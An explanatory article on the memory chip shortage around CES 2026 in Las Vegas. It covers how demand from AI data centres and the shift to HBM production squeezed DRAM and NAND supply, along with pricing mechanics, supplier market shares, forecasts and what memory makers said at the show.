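# The memory chip shortage at CES 2026 in Las Vegas

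## Memory chips, the companies that make them, and the January trade show

The Consumer Electronics Show (CES) is a trade fair held in Las Vegas every January, where companies present the laptops, televisions, cars, toys and game hardware they hope to sell during the year. In January 2026, nearly all of those products needed memory chips, which had become scarce and much more expensive over the preceding months because chip factories had turned to supplying data centres for artificial intelligence. The Star's *AI gobbling up memory chips essential to gadget makers* (2026), an AFP report from the show, called the shortage "a hot topic behind the scenes".

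### Working memory and storage

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a device's working memory. When someone opens a program, the device copies it from storage into DRAM, where the processor can read and change it in a fraction of a millionth of a second. The *FAQ* from DRAMeXchange, the price-tracking division of the research firm TrendForce, explains that DRAM stores each bit, a one or a zero, as an electric charge in its own capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second and loses its contents when the power goes off.

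Devices use NAND flash for storage. Its transistors hold charge for years without power, so photographs and apps are still there after a restart. It is slower than DRAM but costs much less per gigabyte, partly because one cell can hold several bits. A solid-state drive (SSD) consists mainly of NAND flash chips and a controller that manages them.

The XPS 14, which Dell (2026) launched at the show on 6 January, gives an idea of how much memory a laptop contains. Dell's *New XPS 14 Laptop (2026)* lists 16GB of DRAM and a 512GB SSD for the basic version. Dell charged $450 to upgrade to 32GB of somewhat faster DRAM and $850 to upgrade to 64GB. For a phone, the market research firm IDC (2026) used the example of an early 2025 model with 12GB of DRAM and 256GB of storage.

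### Four kinds of DRAM from the same factories

Desktop PCs, servers and many laptops use DDR memory, usually on plug-in modules. DDR5 was the current generation at CES 2026, but many cars and industrial machines still depended on DDR4 or even DDR3. Phones and thin laptops use LPDDR, a low-power version that manufacturers generally solder in place. The XPS 14 has LPDDR, so its maker needs the same type of memory as phone companies. GDDR surrounds the processor on a graphics card and moves data faster than ordinary DDR. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is faster still. It consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside an AI processor, with a very large number of connections between the stack and the processor.

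All four have similar memory cells but differ in the circuitry around the cells and in how the manufacturer packages and tests the chips. They all start as wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, and pass through similar machines in the same chip factories, or fabs. A fab can process a limited number of wafers a month, so if a memory maker uses more of them for HBM, it has fewer left for laptop or phone memory.

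IDC (2025) reported that the big makers had shifted production from memory for phones and PCs to HBM and high-capacity DDR5 for data centres, where margins are higher. Servers and PCs use different DDR5 modules but closely related chips, so data centres compete with PC makers directly as well as through HBM. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) found that cloud companies were ordering ordinary server modules in many capacities at the end of 2025 because they were building general-purpose servers as well as AI servers.

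NAND flash and DRAM are made with different processes, so switching production between them is harder but still possible. Samsung announced in November 2025 that it would switch some NAND production in its Korean fabs to DRAM, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm.

### Three large makers and a fourth

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's DRAM. TrendForce's last quarterly ranking before the show, *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), put SK Hynix at 33.2% of revenue, Samsung at 32.6% and Micron at 25.7%, for a combined 91.5%.

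The Chinese company CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is fourth. The table shows how the shares changed over the following year. Its first two columns come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the last gives newer Counterpoint figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

| Share of DRAM revenue | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
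|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| SK Hynix | 33% | 25% | 29% |
| Micron | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | 5% | 10% | 9% |

TrendForce's numbers are close to these. It put CXMT at 9.5% in the second quarter of 2026, in a ranking published in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

Micron's DRAM revenue rose from $10.65 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $39.75 billion a year later, even though its market share fell by five percentage points. The whole market grew from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion over the same period, according to the TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Most of that growth came from higher prices. Counterpoint put the average price at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, as 凤凰网 reported. At eight gigabits to the gigabyte, the 16GB in a basic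 XPS 14 would come to about $243. That is only a rough estimate because the average also covers server memory and HBM.

HBM is even more concentrated. Counterpoint lists only three suppliers, and SK Hynix took 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64% a year earlier. The Taiwanese firms Nanya, Winbond and PSMC sell chips made with mature processes, and have been gaining customers as the three leaders move to newer processes.

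NAND flash has more makers. Samsung led in the third quarter of 2026 with 28% of revenue, followed by SK Hynix with 19%, and Japan's Kioxia had 15%, according to Counterpoint data reported by 권 (2026) in *3분기 글로벌 낸드 매출 역대 최대⋯삼성전자 1위*. China's YMTC ranked fifth by revenue, with 13%, but third by storage shipped, with 16%, because it sells relatively little to the better-paying server market.

### Contract prices and spot prices

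Most DRAM is sold under contract. The contract price is the price that a large buyer, such as a PC maker, and a memory maker agree on for a set quantity over a set period. They usually negotiate it each quarter, although some reprice monthly or more often. DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* publishes contract prices for PC memory once a month and for phone memory once a quarter.

The spot price is the price of chips for immediate delivery. Distributors and brokers trade at this price, as do module makers such as Kingston, which buy chips and mount them on memory sticks. DRAMeXchange updates its spot prices three times a day. It estimates that only 5–10% of DRAM output is sold on the spot market, though the estimate is undated.

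Spot prices react quickly because they don't depend on periodic contract talks. They normally climb above contract prices in a shortage and fall below them in a glut, as holders try to sell surplus chips. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025), from 22 October, reported that spot prices were already surging and traders were holding back stock while Micron was still pushing PC makers to accept a large contract increase.

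Spot prices are a useful early warning, but not always a reliable one. In July 2019 they rose by 24% on average, while the contract price of mainstream 8GB DDR4 products fell by 10.5%, from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) explained that memory makers had large stocks and that the spot market was too small to absorb them.

Even a real rise takes a while to reach the companies that build devices. Suppose a laptop maker agrees its prices in early October and the spot price jumps two weeks later. Its costs do not change until the January talks. Even then, Tom's Hardware reports, quarterly renegotiation under traditional agreements used to move the price by only about 10%. The company can also build first with older, cheaper chips from its warehouse, and the finished laptops take more weeks to reach the shops, so a jump in October might not affect shop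 prices until spring.

Much of this protection was wearing thin before CES. TrendForce's November 2025 forecast was for conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by 45–50% in a single quarter, far outside the old 10% band. Tom's Hardware also describes a newer kind of agreement, called post-settlement pricing, that removes the delay almost entirely. The buyer pays the agreed price on delivery, then pays the difference at the end of the term if the market has risen. (If the market has fallen, the supplier bears the loss.)

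Memory stocks were shrinking as well. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025) expected that PC makers would have to draw down their stocks. A month later, TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025) found a wide gap in stocks between the largest PC makers and the second tier, which reflected how well each could obtain memory. Some memory makers had cut off particular customers, who then had to buy more expensive ready-made modules. The delay therefore varied by company, and might be months for a big brand with a full warehouse but almost nothing for a small one that had lost its supplier.

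How much the shortage hurts a device maker depends on the bill of materials, the total cost of the parts in a device. TrendForce's *Memory Price Surge to Persist in 1Q26* (2025) reported in December that memory was taking up a growing share of that cost in both phones and PCs, and that brands were having to raise prices and reduce specifications.

### Why new factories could not help quickly

High prices encourage memory makers to produce more, but building a new fab and starting production takes years. The company needs a site with plenty of power and water, where it puts up the building and fits out a cleanroom, a hall with air filtered to keep dust from ruining the circuits. Then it installs the production machines, many of which are built to order, and runs test wafers until enough of the chips on each one work. Even in normal production, a wafer takes months to go through all the steps.

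Memory makers also risk bad timing. The market has a long history of boom and bust, and a fab they order at its peak may open during a glut.

In late December 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were expanding, but that new factories for conventional chips would not start up until 2027 or 2028. Nearly a year later, Counterpoint expected the main new fabs to begin production in 2028. Money committed after the show will take longer to have an effect. On 7 August 2026 SK Hynix approved 54.3 trillion won of spending. According to the electronics-parts vendor Mobius Materials, this will deliver its first cleanroom in June 2029, almost three years after the approval, and chip production there will start only after that.

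Until then, most extra supply has to come from existing fabs. Makers can convert lines from one product to another, or adopt finer manufacturing processes that fit more bits on each wafer. TrendForce expected DRAM shipments to grow in the last quarter of 2026, partly because of such process upgrades.

### CES 2026

The show ran from 6 to 9 January 2026. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a North American trade association, owns and organises it. The CTA's *Attendance Audit Summary* (2026) gives an independently audited attendance of 148,392, including 54,676 exhibit staff and 7,037 people from the media. It also reports more than 4,100 exhibitors, about 1,200 of them startups. The exhibits covered 2.6 million square feet (about 24 hectares), according to the CTA's *CES 2026* (2026).

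Both makers and buyers of memory chips attended CES 2026. South Korea, home to the two largest DRAM makers, had 13,509 attendees, more than any other country except the United States. Lenovo had 970 representatives at the show, Hewlett Packard 365 and Dell 140. Among the big retailers, Amazon had 1,817 and Walmart 362. Over 22,000 of the industry attendees gave artificial intelligence as their main interest, and about 5,100 gave computing.

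The Consumer Technology Association's *Registration Information* limits CES to adults who work in or with the industry. The cheapest pass cost $149 until the start of December and $350 after that. Anyone with a badge, including reporters and competitors, can walk up to a stand on the show floor.

Many companies also take hotel suites. The Consumer Technology Association's *CES 2026 Exhibitor Guide* for the Fontainebleau hotel reserves suites there for meetings and hospitality, and exhibitors need the hotel's written approval to display products. Guests need a key card to reach the suite floors, so each exhibitor has to post two people at the lifts to let visitors up. A company that wants privacy can ask the association to leave its suite out of the show directory.

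Phison (2026), which makes SSD controllers, received both business partners and journalists in its suite. TweakTown's reporter spent the week going between the convention centre and private meetings in the casinos (*Memory crisis expected to last until 2031, supply already allocated for 2026*, 2026).

Avi Greengart, an analyst at the research firm Techsponential, told AFP that exhibitors on the show floor were still making the usual claim that "our thing is the best and damn the RAM cost". In the suites, device makers, retailers and component manufacturers told him "a very different story", saying they would modify products to keep prices near what customers expected to pay.

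## How the shortage built up before the show, 2023 to December 2025

The shortage began with an oversupply. Sales of PCs and phones dropped after the pandemic, and by early 2023 the average stock of DRAM chips had reached 31 weeks' worth, according to Cyprus Mail's *Chip crunch* (2025). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron cut production to stop prices from falling further, and became more cautious about building factories. Samsung slowed work on a new memory factory during the lull and sped it up again only in late 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Global Memory-Chip Shortage Will Cost Us All*.

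Meanwhile, the rush to build AI data centres after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 created huge demand for AI processors, most of them from the American company Nvidia. These processors need HBM, so the memory makers gave it more of their capacity. HBM was also more profitable. Jeff Kim, head of research at KB Securities, estimated that Samsung made an operating margin of about 60% on HBM and about 40% on ordinary DRAM in the third quarter of 2025. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron said it expected the HBM market to grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, more than the whole DRAM market in 2024.

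Older memory was becoming less attractive to make, partly because China's CXMT was selling it too. Samsung told customers in May 2024 that it would stop making one type of DDR4 in 2025, and in June 2025 Micron said that it would stop shipping DDR4 and its phone equivalent within six to nine months. These details come from Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025), an investigation based on interviews with almost 40 people. One of its sources said that CXMT had also ended most of its DDR4 production. (Samsung later changed its mind and kept its line going.)

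Demand for ordinary memory then picked up. Data-centre operators began replacing servers they had bought in 2017 and 2018, phones sold better than expected, and the end of support for Windows 10 pushed people to buy new PCs. In December 2025 Micron estimated that server shipments would grow by a high-teens percentage that year, up from the 10% it had expected three months earlier. Many buyers had little memory in reserve. Contrary Research reports that companies had cut their safety stocks in the summer because they feared tariff costs.

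The memory makers' own inventories were also shrinking. According to TrendForce figures in the Reuters investigation, DRAM suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024, three to eight weeks in July 2025 and two to four in October. The Cyprus Mail article reports a smaller decline, from ten weeks to eight over the year to late 2025, so the exact level is uncertain. Tobey Gonnerman, president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, said in October that server customers had been "swimming in DDR5" only six or eight months before.

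### Three bits for one

HBM needs much more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM. According to Micron, one gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer area to make as three gigabytes of DDR5. The vertical connections through each chip in the stack take up space, and so does the circuitry for the very wide link to the processor. Stacking also wastes chips, because a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack.

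Suppose a memory maker switches 10 of every 100 DDR5 wafers to HBM. Its DDR5 output falls by 10%, and the 10 HBM wafers hold only as many bits as 3.3 DDR5 wafers. Its total output in bits falls by nearly 7%, even though its factories are as busy as before.

One rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which the company showed at CES, has 54 terabytes of LPDDR memory for its central processors and 20.7 terabytes of HBM for its AI processors. Thin laptops also use LPDDR, and 54 terabytes would be enough for about 3,400 laptops with 16GB each.

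The HBM has enough gigabytes for only about 1,300 laptops. But if each gigabyte of HBM takes the wafer capacity of three gigabytes of ordinary memory, it uses the capacity for 62.1 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough for about 3,900 laptops. In total, one rack takes roughly as much DRAM capacity as 7,300 laptops.

This estimate counts a terabyte as 1,000 gigabytes, assumes that LPDDR and DDR5 need the same wafer area per bit, and leaves out the rack's flash storage. It is probably too low for the HBM, because Vera Rubin uses a new generation, HBM4, and Micron says the ratio rises with each generation. At four to one, the HBM alone would equal about 5,200 laptops.

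### OpenAI's letters of intent

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group at South Korea's presidential office. Both groups signed letters of intent to supply memory for Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI is developing with Oracle and SoftBank. The announcements mentioned 900,000 DRAM wafers a month.

The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* got its 40% figure by comparing this with an estimate of the world's DRAM capacity in 2025, about 2.25 million wafers a month. People have since repeated the figure as if OpenAI were already taking 40% of the world's DRAM, which the companies did not announce.

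OpenAI (2025) wrote that Samsung and SK Hynix planned to scale up production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". Samsung (2025) said OpenAI's demand was "projected to reach up to" that number and that Samsung would "contribute toward" meeting it. SK Group (2025) promised a production system that could meet demand of up to 900,000 wafers, but left the actual volumes to further talks. Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, said OpenAI wanted to order the wafers in 2029, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025).

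The 40% figure therefore comes from dividing a target for 2029 by capacity in 2025. Tom's Hardware used a forecast that capacity would grow by 8.7% in 2025. If capacity kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 3.1 million wafers a month in 2029, and 900,000 would be 29% of that, still a very large share for one project.

Samsung and SK Hynix could not have supplied OpenAI with close to 900,000 wafers a month in 2025. Contrary Research put their DRAM capacity in February 2026 at about 680,000 and 620,000 wafers a month, so that amount would have been 69% of their combined capacity. Adding OpenAI's demand to HBM demand could also count some memory twice. SK Group linked its HBM to OpenAI's purchases of AI processors, which suggests that some of it would reach OpenAI inside chips from companies such as Nvidia, whose orders are already part of HBM demand.

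More than a year later, the letters had still not become a firm order for the 900,000 wafers, which Jie (2026), in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*, called "a production target, not a binding order". Altman had just visited both groups in South Korea again, and TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported that neither announced a new memory deal.

The letters may still have affected prices in 2025 by convincing other buyers that supply would tighten. Contrary Research says the announcement pushed prices up further. But it cannot have started the rise, because spot prices had already nearly tripled in the year to September.

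In its statement, SK Group described 900,000 wafers as more than double the industry's HBM capacity, so HBM took fewer than 450,000 of roughly 2.25 million DRAM wafers a month, or at most a fifth. Most DRAM wafers still went into other kinds of memory, but data centre demand for those was high too.

### Orders at any price

In October 2025, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta asked Micron for as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price, according to two people briefed on the talks who spoke to Reuters. Microsoft declined to comment, and the other companies did not respond. The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix to lobby for chips.

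An open-ended order is a serious problem for the other customers. A phone maker can bid only so much for memory because buyers will pay only so much for a phone. A cloud company can pay far more because its expensive AI processors would sit idle without memory, and four of the largest cloud companies had apparently set no limit.

On 29 October, SK Hynix reported a record third-quarter operating profit of 11.38 trillion won ($7.93 billion), and its HBM, other DRAM and NAND flash were all "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). The company had finished negotiating its 2026 HBM supply with major customers. It also said that memory makers were limiting the supply of general-purpose chips by giving HBM priority.

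SK Hynix's results show that data centres were also buying large amounts of ordinary memory. Shipments of DDR5 server modules larger than 128GB more than doubled in one quarter. A single 128GB module holds as much DRAM as eight 16GB laptops. SK Hynix said its customers were shifting from training AI models to running them for users (inference), and spreading this work from AI servers to general-purpose ones.

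On 3 December Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory modules and SSDs to consumers for 29 years. It would keep shipping to shops until the end of February 2026 and honour warranties after that. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said the company wanted to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments" (Micron, 2025).

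The closure shifted chips from people who build or upgrade their own PCs to bigger customers, without reducing the number Micron made. Some of those customers make PCs and phones, a point Micron would stress at CES. Micron's mobile and PC unit had revenue of $4.3 billion in the quarter to November, nearly a third of the company's total. But home PC builders were about to lose one of the best-known brands when modules were already hard to find.

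### Why flash storage ran short too

SSDs became scarce partly because of the way AI models run. The three-to-one trade cannot explain this shortage, because HBM doesn't use NAND flash. A language model saves intermediate results for the text it has already processed, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new word. Long conversations and many simultaneous users make this cache very large. TrendForce reported SK Hynix as saying that data centres were moving the cache out of HBM into ordinary DRAM and then onto SSDs.

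Hard disks were also scarce. Cloud companies keep much of their data on hard disks because they are cheaper than flash, but in 2025 the companies could not get enough of them. Lockwood, who writes about data-centre storage, says that companies such as Microsoft and Meta turned instead to QLC, a cheaper kind of flash that stores four bits in each cell. At the end of the year, several large cloud customers were in the process of approving Micron's 122-terabyte and 245-terabyte QLC drives. The 122-terabyte drive holds as much as 238 of the 512GB drives in a basic laptop.

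Wallace Kou, chief executive of the SSD controller designer Silicon Motion, said that a severe shortage of hard disks, DRAM, HBM and NAND flash all at once had "never happened before", according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). Buyers can usually substitute one for another in some way, but this time every substitute was also short. Samsung was also moving some of its NAND lines to DRAM, which limited flash supply. Lockwood did not expect new flash factories until late 2027 or early 2028.

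### What happened to prices from September to December

Spot prices rose first. In April 2025 they were only 4% higher than a year earlier, but by September they were nearly triple their level of a year earlier, according to TechInsights data in the Cyprus Mail article. By early December, distributors' price quotes that used to last a month were expiring daily or even hourly, Eva Wu, a sales manager at a component trader in Shenzhen, told Reuters.

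Contract prices followed in the autumn. Samsung's contract price for a 32GB DDR5 module, used mainly in servers, rose 60%, from $149 in September to $239 in November. Gonnerman, whose company trades in chips, gave that figure in the Tech Wire Asia article. Conventional DRAM contract prices rose 45–50% in the fourth quarter, and TrendForce forecast another 55–60% for the first quarter of 2026, according to Çelebi (2026). Counterpoint had expected only about 30% by the end of 2025 and possibly 20% more in early 2026.

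Much of this had not yet reached Micron's income. In the quarter to November, its average DRAM price rose about 20% from the previous quarter, and its average NAND price rose by a percentage in the mid-teens. Earlier agreements at lower prices probably explain part of the gap, though the mix of products also affects an average. For the following quarter, Micron forecast revenue of $18.7 billion, up from $13.6 billion, and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of about 68%, up from 56.8%.

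Shop prices rose faster than contract prices. In Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, 32GB of DDR5 for gaming PCs cost around 17,000 yen in mid-October and over 47,000 yen by early December. The price of 128GB kits more than doubled to about 180,000 yen, and at some shops a third of the products had sold out. Many of the modules in shops come from companies that pay spot prices for their chips.

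The prices of finished devices were generally slower to change, with exceptions such as Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers. It raised its prices in October because its memory cost roughly 120% more than a year earlier.

### Explanations for the shortage

Most accounts start with demand from AI, and the orders of October 2025 leave little doubt that it set off the sharpest rise in prices. But total demand changed less than the price rise suggests. In December, Micron raised its estimate of 2025 growth in DRAM demand, measured in bits, by a few percentage points, from the high teens to the low 20s. It also said that customers' forecasts for the coming years had risen sharply. Stocks were nearly gone and factories were full, so the market could absorb even a modest unexpected increase in demand only through higher prices.

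The industry had so little slack because memory makers had underinvested. Supply Chain Connect's *The AI Boom is Driving a Memory Chip Shortage* attributes this to recent downturns, which had also led them to delay expansion. Their caution was reasonable after a slump that had left them with 31 weeks of stock. One memory executive told Reuters that makers were still afraid of building capacity that could end up idle. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights thought one could say in hindsight that "the industry was caught off-guard".

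Hoarding worsened the shortage by an unknown amount. Gonnerman said in October that customers were placing double and triple orders, as they had in earlier shortages. Such customers order the same chips from several suppliers in the hope that one delivers, which makes demand look larger than it is. A trader in Beijing told Reuters that she was holding 20,000 DDR4 units until the price rose. From 1 November the Akihabara shop Ark limited each customer to eight memory and storage products in total.

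Contrary Research goes further and suggests that OpenAI may be buying far more memory than it needs in order to keep it out of devices that could run AI models without the cloud. It compares 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year, with about 3 million for a complete 10-gigawatt Stargate. But this treats the monthly target as a signed purchase and assumes a full year of deliveries at the 2029 rate. The Stargate figure is also wrong, because 3 million circuit boards at half a wafer each come to 1.5 million wafers. Correcting it makes the supposed surplus bigger, but that isn't evidence of hoarding, because OpenAI hasn't placed the order.

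Another explanation is that memory makers preferred higher margins. Kim's estimates of 60% margins for HBM and 40% for ordinary DRAM support this, as does SK Hynix's own statement about its priorities. But the incentive was weakening by the end of 2025. In the quarter to November, Micron's gross margin was 66% in its cloud memory unit, but its mobile and PC unit reached 54%, above the 51% in its other data-centre unit. The mobile and PC margin had risen by 17 percentage points in three months, mainly because of higher prices. Kim expected ordinary memory to become more profitable than HBM in 2026 if prices kept rising.

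Higher margins explain the move into HBM up to mid-2025, but they explain the following months less well. By December Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM, so it could not simply switch those wafers back when laptop memory became more profitable. The forecasts also show no sign that makers were holding back output. Micron planned to ship about 20% more DRAM and NAND in 2026, raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year from $18 billion to $20 billion, and brought forward the first output from its new Idaho factory to mid-2027.

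The explanations fit together fairly well as a sequence. The slump discouraged investment, manufacturers moved capacity to HBM for its better margins, and the AI orders of autumn 2025 arrived when stocks were already low. Panic buying added to the existing shortage.

### IDC's warning in December

On 18 December, less than three weeks before the show, IDC warned that memory would no longer be cheap and plentiful, at least for the next few years. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) argues that the shift towards data centres could be permanent. It calls the competition for wafers "a zero-sum game", because a wafer used to make HBM for an Nvidia processor can't be used to make memory for phones or laptops.

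That claim is close to the truth for DRAM while factories are full. It is less convincing for the laptop SSDs IDC also mentions, because their flash memory comes from different production lines. Total supply was also still growing. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow 16% and NAND supply 17% in 2026, which it considered low by historical standards.

Hutcheson disagreed, seeing a classic shortage, which usually lasts a year or two, and TechInsights was forecasting a chip downturn in 2027. Events up to November 2026 supported IDC's view, at least on how long the shortage would last. By then Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027, and SK Hynix considered its production through 2029 effectively accounted for, although Jie notes that this included volumes still under negotiation.

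IDC kept its official device forecasts unchanged in December but added two scenarios for 2026:

| | Phone shipments | Average phone price | PC shipments | Average PC price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | −2.9% | +3% to +5% | −4.9% | +4% to +6% |
| Pessimistic | −5.2% | +6% to +8% | −8.9% | +6% to +8% |

IDC's official forecast for PCs was already a decline of 2.4%. It expected the shortage to hurt some manufacturers more than others. Memory made up 15–20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10–15% in an expensive one, and makers of cheap phones already had thin margins. Apple and Samsung could secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. IDC expected the largest PC makers to take sales from smaller brands and local assemblers.

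The shortage came at a particularly bad time for the "AI PC", a computer with a processor for running AI models on the machine itself. The industry was counting on these PCs for growth. Microsoft requires at least 16GB of memory for its version, the Copilot+ PC, and many of the better AI PCs were moving to 32GB. IDC warned that manufacturers might have to put less memory in new PCs just as AI software needed more.

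## What the memory makers said in Las Vegas

Sangyeun Cho, who oversees Samsung's semiconductor business in the United States, told AFP that "everybody is screaming for more supply" and cannot find enough. He added that demand from AI was still growing. The Star carried his remarks in AFP's report from 9 January, the last day of the show.

Cho stood to gain from saying this, because customers who fear running out will accept higher prices. But contract prices had already risen steeply in the autumn, so there is little reason to doubt him. AFP did not quote him on which customers Samsung would supply first, an awkward question because Samsung also needs memory for its own phones and televisions.

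Buyers of other kinds of chips were worried too. Jochen Hanebeck, chief executive of the German chipmaker Infineon, told AFP that customers were asking about Infineon's capacity because they had seen what happened with DRAM. The company makes chips that manage the power supply of AI processors, and he thought there was "a good chance for a shortage" in that market as well.

SK Hynix said much less. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, and other executives met Nvidia representatives straight after a speech by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the Fontainebleau hotel. When reporters asked Kwak why he had come to Las Vegas, he replied, "I came for a meeting," according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Unveils HBM4 16-Layer 48GB for the First Time*.

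SK Hynix ran only a customer booth at CES 2026, according to its press release carried by DIGITIMES (2026). At earlier shows it had also held a joint exhibition with the rest of SK Group. Most of the products at the booth were for data centres. They included a new 16-layer HBM stack that holds 48GB, as much as the DRAM in three basic laptops. At the three-to-one ratio that Micron gives for HBM, making the stack takes as much wafer capacity as making the memory for nine such laptops. SK Hynix also showed LPDDR6, the next generation of memory for phones and thin laptops, which it promoted for running AI on the device.

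SK Hynix wrote in its account of the trip that Kwak had met about 25 customers and partners to discuss HBM and other AI memory. It also wrote that demand for AI computing had grown 100-fold in three years and would grow another 100-fold in the next five, without explaining how this growth was measured. It did not mention the shortage of memory for phones and PCs. The company had little commercial reason to bring it up, since it had nearly sold out its 2026 production by October.

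### Record profits in the week of the show

On 8 January, the third day of CES, Samsung published its estimate for the last quarter of 2025. Sales were about 93 trillion won and operating profit was about 20 trillion won, or $13.8 billion at the exchange rate in The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics expects 208% growth in operating profit for Q4 2025* (2026). The two figures are easy to mix up in a headline, and anyone who takes the first for profit overstates Samsung's earnings more than fourfold. The notice from Samsung (2026) also has the earlier quarters:

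| Trillion won | Q4 2024 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 75.79 | 86.06 | about 93 |
| Operating profit | 6.49 | 12.17 | about 20 |

Samsung's sales rose by about 17 trillion won over the year and its profit by about 13.5 trillion, so nearly four-fifths of the extra sales became profit. Samsung was getting higher prices for its chips. If it had simply made and sold more goods, it would normally have spent much more of that money on materials, machines and wages.

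The full results at the end of January confirmed this. The chip division earned 16.4 trillion won in the quarter, 470% more than a year earlier, according to CRN Asia's *Samsung's chip division delivers record Q4 profit as AI demand soars*. That implies a profit of about 2.9 trillion won a year earlier, so chips account for nearly all of the increase in Samsung's profit. The rest of the company, including phones and televisions, earned about 3.6 trillion won in both quarters.

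SK Hynix reported in the same week that its operating profit for 2025 had doubled to 47.2 trillion won, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung Electronics posts record profit on AI demand* (2026). Samsung promised to keep spending on more advanced processes and on upgrading its existing lines.

Micron had published its results on 17 December, three weeks before the show. In the quarter to 27 November, its revenue was $13.64 billion, up from $8.71 billion a year earlier, and its net income was $5.24 billion, up from $1.87 billion, according to Micron (2025). Revenue rose by $2.3 billion from the previous quarter, while the cost of goods sold fell by almost $0.3 billion. Micron shipped only slightly more DRAM, so most of the gain came from higher prices.

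### "We're sold out for 2026"

Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told CNBC, "We're sold out for 2026." He blamed the three-to-one trade-off between HBM and conventional memory. Channel Insider's *Global Memory Shortage Deepens Amid AI Surge* (27 February 2026) quotes the interview but doesn't say when it took place or whether it was in Las Vegas.

A sold-out supplier has promised its output to customers, so a laptop maker with a contract still receives chips. Companies that want more chips than their contract provides, or that have no contract, have trouble getting them.

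Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, had said in December that the company would be able to meet only "half to two-thirds" of demand even from key customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call*. Micron planned to ship about 20% more memory in 2026. If these customers' demand had stopped growing and they had received a proportional share of the increase, they would still have got only 60% to 80% of what they asked for.

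The true gap may have been smaller, because some buyers were placing double and triple orders. But AI companies also described limits on their work. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told CNBC that physical constraints were "constraining a lot of deployment", as Channel Insider reported. The shortage therefore affected data centres as well as consumers.

Christopher Moore, vice-president of marketing in Micron's mobile and PC unit, gave a much longer explanation to Zuhair, who interviewed him for the hardware site Wccftech in *Micron Exclusive*. Zuhair does not say when or where they spoke, but the interview had been published by 12 January, the Monday after CES, when TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Sees Memory Crunch Through 2028* (2026) summarised it.

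Moore said that data centres' share of the memory market had risen from 30–35% to 40% and then to 50–60%. He called this an industry problem, with Micron and its competitors all rushing to serve the same customers and "not enough supply to go around".

A shift of this size can shrink the supply for everyone else even while total production grows. Suppose the industry makes 100 units of memory and data centres take 35, leaving 65 for phones, PCs, cars and other uses. Production then rises by 20%, the growth Micron expected for the industry in 2026. If data centres take half of the 120 units, 60 remain, and if they take 60%, only 48 remain. This example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the actual loss, because Moore did not say how many years the change in share took, and production would have grown by more than 20% over more than a year.

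### The request for fewer memory sizes

Micron wanted customers to help it get more chips out of its existing fabs. Moore told Zuhair that switching a fab from one chip design to another lowers its output, because the machines have to stop. So Micron was trying to run as few designs as possible and asking customers to keep their orders steady. Moore gave the example of customers who used to move from 12GB to 16GB, or from 16GB to 24GB.

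In December Micron was shipping a 16-gigabit version of its newest phone memory chip and sending customers samples of a 24-gigabit version. Eight of the 16-gigabit chips give a device 16GB of memory, and eight of the 24-gigabit chips give it 24GB. The two chips need different sets of masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto a wafer. When a fab switches from one chip to the other, its engineers also have to load new settings and check the first wafers before they resume normal production.

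Some changes of size can use the same chip. For example, a manufacturer can also make 12GB from six 16-gigabit chips if the device's design allows it. Moore said that he had simplified his explanation.

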